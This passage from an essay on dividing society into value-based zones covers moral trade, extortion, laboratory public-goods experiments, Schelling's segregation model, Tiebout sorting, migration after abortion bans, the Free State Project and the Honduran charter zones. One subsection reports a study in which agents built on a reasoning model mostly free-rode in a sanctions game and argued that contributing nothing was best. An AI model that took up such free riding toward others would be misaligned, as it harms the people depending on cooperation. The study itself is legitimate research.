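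A minimum that includes animals and digital minds gives up much of the idea of partition. Ord (2015) notes in *Moral Trade* that some people consider abortion or eating meat the moral equivalent of murder, while others think abortion is a right or see nothing wrong with eating meat. People who see either practice as murder have as much reason to want it banned in every zone as they have to want torture banned. If any group could add its gravest objection to the list of universal bans, zones would have little left to decide. If every group had to agree, a single group of torturers could block the rule against torture. Under majority vote, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, the majority may ban things that it does not especially value but a minority values highly.

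The minimum rules could cover only serious harm to beings who have not consented to it. Distaste would not count as harm, so Williams's majority could not use the rules against the minority it hates. People would still disagree about who counts as a victim, and disagreements of that kind are part of why they wanted separate zones.

### How people treat those whose conduct they condemn

People's demands for common rules will depend partly on how well they can tolerate conduct they condemn. In 2005 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis compared moral convictions with equally strong nonmoral attitudes. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. In groups with mixed opinions, they also showed less goodwill and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling the dispute.

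People with opposed convictions wanted distance from each other, so they might welcome separate zones. But their difficulty with procedures suggests they may struggle to set up the framework authority together. The experiments did not show whether people stop objecting to conduct when it happens far away from them.

Moral disapproval does not always lead to hostile behavior. In later economic games, even the Americans with the most polarized moral views of the two parties seemed reluctant to engage in a mild form of hostility toward the other side.

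People may also be wrong about what their opponents believe. In eight studies, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many people on the other side approve of obvious wrongs such as embezzlement and child pornography (*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*). Better information might therefore remove some objections to other zones. Such mistakes could be harder to correct in an archipelago like Alexander's, where each colony controls how much outside information it lets in.

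### Paying others to change what they do

When an objection remains despite better information, the objecting group may be able to offer the other something in return for stopping. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the same cause but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul thinks that several hundred extra dollars for the poor are well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents.

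Zones could make similar deals. Suppose the people of one zone would give up their slaughterhouses in exchange for at least 5 units of resources, and a neighboring zone would give up to 20 units to see them closed. Any amount between 5 and 20 leaves both zones better off by their own standards. At 12 units, the first zone gains 7 and its neighbor gains 8. They can make this deal without settling who is right about animals and without any authority forcing its way into the zone.

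Governments and charities already pay for changes inside other countries. In 1987 Conservation International, an environmental organization, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. According to Pelc, more than 140 such deals have followed. Norway and other wealthy countries also support the Amazon Fund, which pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil.

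Each side of a deal needs reason to trust the other. Victoria must believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. The friends could check on each other, or each could deposit money that they would lose by cheating. Victoria must also believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks it is much harder to achieve, since even Paul may not know what he would have done without the deal. Moral trade can also encourage the conduct it is meant to stop, because someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might take it up in the hope that others will pay him to give it up.

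According to Pelc, moral trade can never be as good for either party as having the other agree with her. It also requires each side to care less about something that matters a great deal to the other. A vegetarian who is indifferent to software can agree to use only open-source programs, and in return an open-source advocate who is indifferent to food can give up meat. Such deals become rarer when every issue divides people along the same political line. Dividing territory by comprehensive worldview might cause the same problem, because neighboring zones would disagree about nearly everything and could offer few concessions without giving up something they care about.

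Claims to a unique object are especially hard to trade. Ord considers two people who would achieve most by working together on one project but disagree about which one. They could take turns, draw lots, or have one compensate the other. Worshippers could take turns using a holy site, but a temple and a mosque cannot take turns standing on it. Compensation may also backfire. Pelc cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people faced with compromising a sacred value became more committed to it.

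### Moral trade between partisans

Ord also describes deals between people on opposite sides of the same issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control group. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity. The deal can make sense even if each believes their own side uses money twice as well, and so sees the two political gifts together as worth a net $500 to their cause. Each would still prefer the Oxfam gift if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

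Pelc tested such deals in two survey experiments, reported in a 2025 draft. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposing one. The two could agree to give their money to a charity instead. Of those who considered gifts to Democratic and Republican causes, 86.2% would accept the deal. For groups supporting and opposing abortion rights, 73% would.

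Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and offered public parks as the alternative to their party. About 83% still accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. How committed the opponent was made little difference, although Pelc's model predicted that people would gain more by getting a committed opponent to hold back.

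Respondents in the first survey worried more about being cheated than about betraying their principles. When Pelc asked for their main reason to hesitate, about 27% of those who considered party donations said they did not trust the other person to keep the deal, while only 4% said they would be betraying their beliefs. On abortion, the figures were 23% and 12%. People became less willing to make a deal after reading that members of Congress trade votes, although Pelc had expected the opposite.

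These high rates of agreement are only weak evidence that zones could settle their differences by trading, because the money was imaginary and nobody had to pay an opponent or put up with conduct they found abhorrent. Pelc did not find a statistically significant effect of the trade on how respondents felt about the other party. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc more hopefully suggests that moral trade may foster political tolerance.

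Some people have tried moral trade. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. In 2012 a site called RePledge planned to redirect opposing political donations to charity, but it closed before making any trades. Ord suspects it closed because of unresolved legal questions, but Pelc says the regulator approved the plan and the site ran out of money.

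### Threats

The nosy preferences that make moral trade possible also expose people to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he complies, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, he would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed. If Bob cared only about what happened in his own territory, he would have no reason to give in.

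It can be difficult to tell a threat from an offer of moral trade. A neighbor who pays the people of a zone to close their slaughterhouses is making a trade if they run them because they like meat, but is being extorted if they opened them only to get the money. The slaughterhouses look the same in either case, so a framework authority that banned threats would have to judge motives. It could avoid this by banning the conduct itself, which is a further argument for a common minimum. The minimum would make threats of torture less credible, but people could still threaten conduct that only some groups abhor.

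Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could destroy much of the future's value even if people rarely carried them out. The damage depends on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. The table below shows the future's value as a percentage of what it could have been worth without threats, assuming that all resources not used to carry out threats produce the greatest possible good.

| Harm from one unit of resources, compared with the good it could do | 0.1% of resources used to carry out threats | 1% of resources used to carry out threats |
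|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.8% | 98% |
| 10 times as great | 98.9% | 89% |
| 100 times as great | 89.9% | −1% |
| 1,000 times as great | −0.1% | −901% |

The lower rows could be true for different reasons. Some moral views give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. Even if the two are weighed equally, extreme suffering might take far fewer resources to produce than happiness of the same intensity.

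On other views, there is a limit to how much good the world can contain but not to how much bad. If one adds up the good and the bad separately, more happiness adds nothing once the good reaches its limit, while each carried-out threat still makes the world worse. If both have the same limit and a very large future reaches both, the total is zero at best. If one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, and does not weigh the bad much more heavily, additional good can make up for the harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is still likely in that case.

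Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make them, and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject deeply. Little public research exists, partly because writers worry that explaining how threats work could encourage people to make them.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher on ways to reduce future suffering, suggested one defense against extortion in 2018. A party could adopt a "surrogate goal", such as preventing the creation of some harmless object, and care about it enough that extortionists would threaten to make the object instead of threatening to hurt someone. No one would suffer if they carried out that threat. The defense works only if extortionists believe that the party cares about the surrogate goal, and it does not stop them from collecting payments.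 A legal system that reliably prevented threats would also protect resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all the groups would agree to one or that it would last.

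## Experiments and simulations in which people choose their community

Nozick expected people to find good communities by trying them and moving on, and most later designs also depend on people moving. Economists have tested small versions of this idea in the laboratory, usually with a public-goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the group. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by free riding, which means keeping her money and taking a share of what the others put in.

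### Free riders follow cooperators

Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, let players choose their group. They split 90 students at the University of Karlsruhe into ten separate populations of nine, each starting as three groups of three, and each population played 30 rounds. From the second round on, a player could stay, switch to another group or start a new one, and she could see how large and how generous each group had been. Moving cost her 5 units of the game's currency. She then had 10 tokens, each worth 1 unit if she kept it.

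Each contributed token gave every member 0.6 units in a group of three and 0.55 units in a group of four. Three players who contributed everything earned 18 units each. A fourth player, whom the group could not turn away, would raise everyone's earnings to 22 if she also contributed everything. If she contributed nothing, the other three would fall to 16.5 each, while she would earn 26.5, minus the 5 units for moving.

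Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, but contributions then fell and members began to leave. The more generous players tended to leave large groups for small ones, and the less generous followed once those groups had grown. Both kinds of player moved about equally often. Players made an average of 41 moves per population, and stable communities never formed. Players would have earned the most if all nine had stayed in one group and contributed all their tokens. On average, however, all nine were together in only 7 of the 30 rounds, and players contributed about half their tokens.

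Of the 32 players who started a new group, 21 contributed all their tokens while they were still alone in it, even though each token then returned only 0.7 units. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other cooperators, but free riders could see it too. Cooperators want to be in groups with one another and free riders want to join them, so the resulting chase resembles the endless cycle of A, B and C in Nozick's framework.

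Easier movement does not seem to solve the problem. In *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, which covered 40 groups, groups grew and declined faster when people could move more easily, but cooperation stayed at the same level. This suggests that Alexander's free tickets would do little for a community that has to accept everyone. It also supports letting communities choose their members, and counts against Ramsahoye's legal right to enter. But the experiments probably exaggerate how often people would move. Ehrhart and Keser charged players who moved half of what they could earn in a round by keeping all their tokens, but nobody had to leave a family, a job or a language behind.

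### Communities that can punish free riders

A community that cannot refuse newcomers may still be able to punish them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, with 84 people in seven groups of twelve. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

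In each of the game's 30 rounds, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the community's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it among the community's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could use to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 40 tokens a round when everyone kept their first 20 tokens and 52 when everyone contributed them.

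In the original experiment, only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. Those who chose it earned less than the others before round five (about 37 tokens a round compared with 43) but more after it (about 47 compared with 41). By the last round, 93% had chosen it, and they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished anyone, so a community did not need every member to punish.

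| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
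| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The replication met all of its criteria in five laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. More than half of the players chose sanctions in the first round everywhere, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment did not recur. There is therefore good evidence that people end up in the community with sanctions, but much weaker evidence that they avoid it at first.

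These results bear on the worry that free exit would undermine strict communities. Players could leave in every round, and by the end most chose to live under sanctions. But the only alternative was a poor community full of free riders. A member of one of Alexander's strict colonies could move to a capital that admits everyone, and she might well do so if it were prosperous.

In a later paper on the same kind of game, Irlenbusch and his co-authors concluded that the community with punishment succeeded mainly because its members had chosen to join it, and less because it grew slowly. If so, the result may not extend to children, who do not choose the community they grow up in, and none of these experiments included people born into a group.

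Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, document that players also commonly punish those who behave well toward the group. Where many people do this, a community with sanctions might drive out its cooperators. Lo Iacono and colleagues mention an experiment in Turkey that supported the original findings, but are reluctant to extend their own conclusions to places with different cultural traditions.

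### Language models in the same game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had AI language models play almost the same game. Each run used seven agents based on the same model and lasted 15 rounds. The instructions gave the agents the rules but no goal.

Agents based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B behaved much like the human players. They chose sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens. Agents based on OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose sanctions 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. One agent explained that contributing nothing was the best strategy where nobody could enforce cooperation. Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people in the original experiment mostly punished.

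Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. But all their reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the result might be due to something else about how that company trained them. Two of the five reasoning setups were also run only once. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment is more useful for showing that the same two communities, with the same freedom to move, can lead to cooperation or to its collapse, depending on which models are choosing between them.

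### Sorting people with different tastes

A partition is meant for people who want different things, but everyone in the games above could earn money in the same ways. *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting* (Robbett 2014) studied people who preferred different levels of a public good and could move freely between communities. When all residents of a community had to pay equal taxes, people sorted into stable communities with others who shared their preferences. But these communities often failed to provide the level of the good that suited their residents best.

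Designs that rely on people moving one at a time could leave them stuck, even if they live among people who share their values. Suppose five people who want a large park all live in a town with low taxes and a small park. They would prefer a town with high taxes, but the only one available is empty, and whoever moved there first would have to pay for the park alone. Nobody moves, although all five would gain by moving together. Nozick would not call the low-tax town stable, because in his model a group can leave together. Alexander's archipelago also deals with this problem, since he gives each ship to a whole group.

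Incomplete sorting can also hurt people who are unable to move. Teachers can show students this effect with the classroom experiment in *Local Residential Sorting and Public Goods Provision*.

In the laboratory, experimenters give players different tastes by paying them different amounts for the same result. A player in the wrong community loses a little money, which is unlike living under laws that she thinks permit murder. Her earnings also depend only on what happens in her own community, so she has no nosy preferences about other communities. Such experiments can show how free riding or poor coordination might undermine a partition, but they cannot show that people with opposed moral convictions would leave one another alone after sorting themselves.

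### Mild preferences can separate people sharply

Even when everyone gets the neighbors they asked for, the overall pattern may be one that nobody wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) with simulations he worked out by hand. He put 35 pluses and 35 zeros, each standing for a person, in random order along a line. Everyone wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbors, four on each side, to be of their own kind. The 26 people who were dissatisfied at first took turns, from left to right, moving to the nearest place that met this demand.

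The first to move was the plus second from the left. The left end of the line looked like this before and after his move, with the mover in bold:

| | Left end of the line |
|---|---|
| Before | 0 **+** 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + |
| After | 0 0 0 0 + + 0 **+** + 0 0 + |

He was near the end of the line, so he had only five neighbors within range, and one of them was a plus. He passed six people and stopped at the first place where four of his eight neighbors were pluses. His move also changed other people's neighborhoods, which could make satisfied people dissatisfied or the reverse.

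After everyone had taken a turn, eight people were newly dissatisfied, and they moved in a second round. That satisfied everyone, but the line now consisted of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbors were of her own kind, though nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty of the 70 people had no neighbor of the other kind. A line that alternated between pluses and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

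How much people separate depends on how many similar neighbors they want. Schelling also used a checkerboard with some empty squares, where a person's neighbors were those on the eight surrounding squares. When people wanted half their neighbors to be like themselves, they ended up with at least four like neighbors for every unlike one. When they wanted about a third, the ratio was below 1.5 to one, so the separation was slight. In another version, people wanted three neighbors like themselves and did not care who else lived nearby, yet about three-quarters of all neighbors ended up alike.

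A partition that relied on free movement could therefore produce zones much more uniform than their residents wanted, and people who preferred mixed zones might find none to live in. Schelling also warned that one can seldom infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Two religions could end up in separate zones even if their members could have lived together.

More freedom to move does not always help. Schelling modeled a small minority scattered along a line and limited how far its members could travel. Members who could not reach a place where four of their eight neighbors were like them would settle for three. They gathered in small clusters that grew as others arrived. Everyone ended up with half their neighbors like them, as they had originally wanted, and traveled less far than they would have without the limit.

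Schelling did not claim that this process explains most actual segregation. He left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and thought individual choice might matter less than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. American Scientist (2013) adds that, despite dozens of variants, researchers had proved little about the model mathematically. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to separate people, but not how often they are the actual cause.

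### Why an unstable voting rule may sort people better

People in Schelling's model care only about who their neighbors are. Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, simulated people who care about local policies, and found that a community's political institutions affect how well people sort. The model is named after Tiebout's theory that people choose a local government by moving. Seagren (2015), in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*, describes the simulated people as having different preferences and choosing the jurisdiction whose policies satisfy them most. Each jurisdiction's policies depend on who lives there and how they make political decisions.

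Some institutions become less stable as residents' preferences become more varied, so their policies keep changing. Kollman and colleagues found that these institutions do relatively badly with only one jurisdiction but relatively well with several.

An invented example shows how one step can produce this result. Two towns each have three residents who want a park and two who do not. Under steady majority rule, both towns build a park. The four people who do not want one are outvoted, and they have no reason to move because the other town has a park too. Suppose a less stable voting rule lets the minority in the second town win once, and the town closes its park. The three residents there who want a park move to the first town, and the two in the first town who do not want one move to the second. The first town now has six residents who all want a park, and the second has four who do not.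 All ten people get the policy they want, and neither town's policy changes again because its residents agree.

If all ten people had lived in one town, the same upset would only have done harm, because six of them would have lost their park and had no other town to move to.

Kollman and colleagues explain their result by comparing it with simulated annealing, a computer method for finding good solutions. The program sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it escape a solution that is better than its close neighbors but worse than others farther away. It accepts fewer such changes as the search goes on. In the towns, disagreement causes similar random changes, which become rarer as people sort themselves.

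*Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation* presents a simulation in which towns can secede. In it, differences in income and the towns' power to tax substantially affect where people live and how cities form.

For a partition, the comparison suggests that zones should be free to change their policies while people are still sorting themselves, even if this leads to some bad decisions. But the benefit depends on whether people can move soon after a vote goes against them. The park lovers in the example lose very little if they can leave at once. If the vote had banned their religion, or if they could not afford to move, they would have good reason to prefer a more stable rule.

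## Field data on whether people move to match their values

### Tiebout's model of choosing a government by moving

The idea that people choose a government by moving began as an answer to a problem in public finance. A town deciding how much parkland to provide needs to know how much its residents value it. But each resident has reason to understate this, because she can enjoy the park while others pay the tax. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could solve the problem. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) replied that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A couple with children may pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer may pick one with a municipal course.

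His model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. Nothing one town does helps or harms another. Each town's taxes and services are more or less fixed, and people go wherever these suit them best.

Each town also has a best size, because some resource in it is fixed. Tiebout imagines residents whose tastes call for a 500-yard beach for 13,000 people. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town cannot double its population, since 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards. Anyone who arrives after the town is full must accept the next best town, and how much she loses depends on how similar the two towns are.

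Tiebout also considered a version with infinitely many towns and no advantage to living in a larger one. Everyone then gets exactly what she wants, because each person can live alone in a town and be its government. Tiebout called this solution trite, but Yampolskiy's private universes come close to it.

Tiebout knew that real people lack perfect knowledge and pay to move. If lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches, and a resident who never swims must decide whether the tax she would save is worth the cost of leaving. A town can also benefit when its neighbor sprays trees against disease, or suffer when its neighbor neglects law enforcement. He thought larger authorities should handle the most important of these effects.

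Values come up only in footnotes to his article. In one, he mentions that people want to live among "nice" people, and expects a wider choice of towns to help with this too. In another, he contrasts broadcasting with national defense. Someone who enjoys the radio may not mind if her neighbor pays less for it, but someone who wants a strong army thinks her neighbor ought to want one as well. This second attitude is a nosy preference, which she cannot satisfy by moving.

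### How many separate communities are worth having

With more communities, policies fit people more closely, but each community has to pay for its own government. Alesina and Spolaore (1997) studied this trade-off for countries in *On the Number and Size of Nations*. A large country spreads its fixed costs over many taxpayers, but any one policy suits more of its people badly.

An invented example shows the tradeoff between lower taxes and laws closer to people's views. Suppose 1,200 people differ only in how strict they want the law to be, with one person at each step of an evenly spaced scale. Every nation spends 10,000 units on government whatever its size, taxes its members equally and sets its law at the midpoint of their views. Each step between a person's view and the law is as bad for her as paying one more unit in tax.

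| Nations | Members of each | Tax per person | Average loss from an unsuitable law | Average total cost | Total cost for a person at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| 8 | 150 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 104.2 | 141.7 |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 300 | 33.3 | 75 | 108.3 | 183.3 |
| 3 | 400 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 225 |

People are best off on average with six nations. The people at the edge of each nation would rather have eight, because they pay the same tax as everyone else for a law that suits them least. If they can break away, there will be more nations than the average person would want.

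Similarly, in Alesina and Spolaore's model, democratization leads to secessions, and there are generally more countries than is efficient. The working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* adds that suitable redistribution could prevent this. In the example, people near the midpoint could pay those at the edge about 8 units each to accept six nations. The model also implies more countries where economies are more integrated, since a small country that trades freely does not need a large home market. By the same reasoning, a framework authority that kept trade open and paid for a common defense would allow smaller zones. But people in the model care only about their own country's policies, so it leaves out anyone who objects to a neighboring country's laws.

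### Whether people sort themselves as moving becomes cheaper

If the cost of moving keeps people in towns that don't suit them, they should sort themselves more finely as moving gets cheaper. In *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, Rhode and Strumpf (2003) extended Tiebout's model to derive a testable prediction: as moving gets cheaper, communities should differ more, or at least no less, in what their residents want and what their governments provide. Moving became much cheaper between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries. Rhode and Strumpf examined a sample of US municipalities and every municipality around Boston from 1870 to 1990, and every US county from 1850 to 1990.

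The differences shrank in all three sets of places. No surveys from 1870 recorded what Americans thought about parks and taxes, so Rhode and Strumpf had to infer preferences from other characteristics, which an earlier version of their paper listed as age, education, income, race, home ownership, religious affiliation and election results. They concluded that forces working against Tiebout sorting had mattered most in people's choices of where to live.

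This is strong evidence against the view that local services alone determine where people live, though some people may still move for them. Differences between places may also shrink because immigrants' grandchildren become more alike or because state governments impose common standards, and either change could hide much of the sorting. The data also end in 1990.

A simulation of households' choices suggests the opposite. *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (Bayer and McMillan, 2011) estimated what households want and then calculated what they would do if commuting cost less. In the simulation, segregation by race and education rose markedly, and segregation by income rose somewhat, because households found it easier to live near others like themselves. The simulation isolates the effect of cheaper travel, while the historical data include everything else that changed over more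 than a century. Both results could be right if cheaper travel encourages sorting but other changes have outweighed it.

### Moves for clean air and good schools

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested Tiebout's mechanism more directly. If people move for public goods, a neighborhood whose air becomes cleaner should gain residents. If the improvement is large, the neighborhood should also become richer relative to other places, because wealthier people outbid others for housing there. Banzhaf and Walsh compared small neighborhoods in urban California as polluting factories appeared and disappeared during the 1990s, and found strong evidence that households move for air quality.

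Almost everyone prefers clean air, so when a neighborhood gets cleaner, the people who move in don't necessarily value clean air more than those who move out. They may just be able to pay more for it. Such moves separate rich from poor, but a partition based on values would need people to separate because they want different things.

House prices are another measure of what people want. In *A Unified Framework for Measuring Preferences for Schools and Neighborhoods* (2007), Patrick Bayer, Fernando Ferreira and Robert McMillan used detailed census data from the San Francisco Bay Area to compare homes on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries. Two homes a street apart have much the same shops, parks and commute, so a difference in price should mostly reflect the schools and the neighbors. The neighbors differ because families who care about education buy on the side with the better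 school. Bayer and his co-authors therefore estimated the value of schools and neighbors together.

Households would pay less than 1% more for a home when a school's average performance rose by 5%, which is well below earlier estimates. Much of what they seemed to pay for richer and better-educated neighbors was for other good features of the places where those neighbors lived. Households' preferences also varied considerably. They preferred neighbors of their own race and level of education, but these are poor guides to what someone thinks is right.

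### Whether partisans move toward one another

Party allegiance is a closer measure of values, though still a crude one. In *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* (2017), Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall compared where American partisans say they want to live with where they move. In two survey experiments, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer places that were Democratic, dense and racially diverse. But when Mummolo and Nall looked at actual moves, they found that partisans were not, on average, moving to more politically distinctive communities. They prioritized qualities that members of both parties want in a home, which left them little room to choose by politics.

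Yet Americans do live apart by party. In 2021, Jacob Brown and Ryan Enos measured this separation for more than 180 million registered voters, using the party of each voter's nearest neighbors. Many voters had almost no neighbors from the other party, and voters were separated by party even within the same city or neighborhood. *Partisan spatial sorting in the United States*, by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Rebecca Sullivan (2022), used election results instead and found that separation had grown in recent decades.

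These findings are compatible with Mummolo and Nall's because places can become more partisan without anybody moving for political reasons. Suppose two counties each have 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans. If 100 Republicans leave the first county for the second and 100 Democrats go the other way, the first has 600 Democrats and the second has 400. Election results would look the same if nobody moved but 100 Republicans in the first county and 100 Democrats in the second switched parties.

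In *Does residential sorting explain geographic polarization?*, Gregory Martin and Steven Webster used voter registration records to follow individual voters as they moved. Democrats and Republicans tended to choose different places, though apparently because of features such as population density and not to find political allies. In a simulation, these tendencies were about five times too weak to sustain the existing geographic separation between the parties. Martin and Webster concluded that where people live must influence their politics.

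Brown, Enos and others later estimated how much different causes contributed to the growth in partisan separation between 2008 and 2020. The growth came mainly from younger voters replacing older ones in areas that were becoming more Democratic, and from residents who stayed and switched to their neighbors' party in areas that were becoming more Republican. Migration was not the main cause in either type of area.

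Whether people adopt the views common around them matters more for a partition than the small number of moves made for political reasons. If they do, a zone's residents may come to share its values because they live there. They would then be satisfied by their own standards and have no wish to leave, but this wouldn't show that the zone had attracted people whose idealized values already matched. Some of the agreement might disappear if they reflected on their values while living somewhere else.

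### Moves after states diverged on abortion and gender

A voter's party does not show how much a particular law matters to them. The US Supreme Court made a better test possible in June 2022, when it ended the constitutional right to abortion and let each state set its own rules. Some states banned nearly all abortions within weeks, while others strengthened access.

In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (2025), Daniel Dench, Jason Lindo and colleagues compared movement out of states that had total abortion bans with movement elsewhere. They used change-of-address requests to the US Postal Service, which show that a household moved but not why. The bans increased net departures, and the effect grew over the first year. In the last quarter they studied, the states with bans lost more than 36,000 residents because of them. The effect was larger for people living alone than for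 families, which may mean that younger adults were more likely to leave.

At that rate, the states would lose fewer than 2 of every 1,000 residents in a year. The loss could become important if it continued for a decade, but so far nearly everyone who disagrees with a ban has stayed. The people who leave may also have practical reasons that have little to do with living among people who share their morals, such as fear that a hospital will delay treating a miscarriage. The postal data measure net movement, so they could miss people who disagree about abortion and move in opposite directions.

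States have also diverged over the treatment of transgender people. Of the more than 90,000 respondents to the 2022 U.S. Transgender Survey, 47% had thought about moving to another state because of laws their own state had passed or considered, and 5% had moved for that reason. The respondents volunteered, so the figures may not represent all transgender Americans. Even people whom a law affects personally seem far more likely to consider moving than to move.

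### The Free State Project

In 2001 the political scientist Jason Sorens proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state, where they would be numerous enough to influence its government. Participants in his Free State Project chose New Hampshire in a 2003 vote. They signed a pledge to move within five years of the project's 20,000th signature.

The pledge addresses a problem seen in the laboratory, where players stayed in a community that didn't suit them because nobody wanted to leave first. A libertarian who signed did not have to move until thousands of others had promised to do the same. The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, which set the deadline for moving at February 2021. By its own count, a little over 6,000 participants had moved by 2022, or about three for every ten pledges.

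People gave up nothing by signing, and some signed more than a decade before the deadline, so the shortfall is not surprising. It still suggests that coordination is only part of the problem, since most of these people had promised to move and had others waiting to join them. Moving to New Hampshire also required little sacrifice. The state is prosperous and has no general income or sales tax, and movers did not have to learn a new language or get a visa.

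The people who moved to New Hampshire have had disproportionate influence, because the state's lower house has 400 seats and a candidate needs few votes to win one. But the state already had more than a million residents who had not joined the project, and when the newcomers succeed, the laws change for those residents too. Alexander's colonists avoid this problem because they sail to empty islands.

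### Charter cities and the Honduran zones

In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, which would give people new places to choose from. A developing country would set aside empty land, write a charter of rules for it and admit anyone who wanted to live under those rules. A trusted foreign government would guarantee the charter, so that settlers would not have to rely on the host country's word alone.

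Honduras was the first country to try something similar, in 2011. Romer advised the government but withdrew the next year over a deal with developers that it had not told him about, and no foreign government became a guarantor. The campaigning website PeaceLink, which opposes the zones, describes what followed in *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*. Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the scheme. In December, Congress removed four of the judges. A month later it amended the constitution to allow a new version, the Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Each zone could have its own taxes, courts, labor law and police.

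Three zones went into operation. Ciudad Morazán was for manufacturing and Orquídea for growing vegetables for export. The best known was Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The American company Honduras Próspera Inc. runs it with money from Silicon Valley investors, and it offers low taxes and light regulation, especially of medical research. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, the company claims on its website that the zone has more than 500 active firms and 1,700 residents from 40 countries. Erick Brimen, the company's chief executive, says the zone peaked at about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs. All these figures come from the company, and they do not show how many people moved to Próspera to live under its rules.

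Próspera also attracted the objections that any partition faces. Residents of Crawfish Rock, a neighboring village, protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. Fernando García Rodríguez, whom a later government appointed as commissioner against the zones, told la diaria that Próspera was an experiment to see whether the state could be eliminated. He also worried about medical research that he said was uncertified.

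### The repeal and the arbitration

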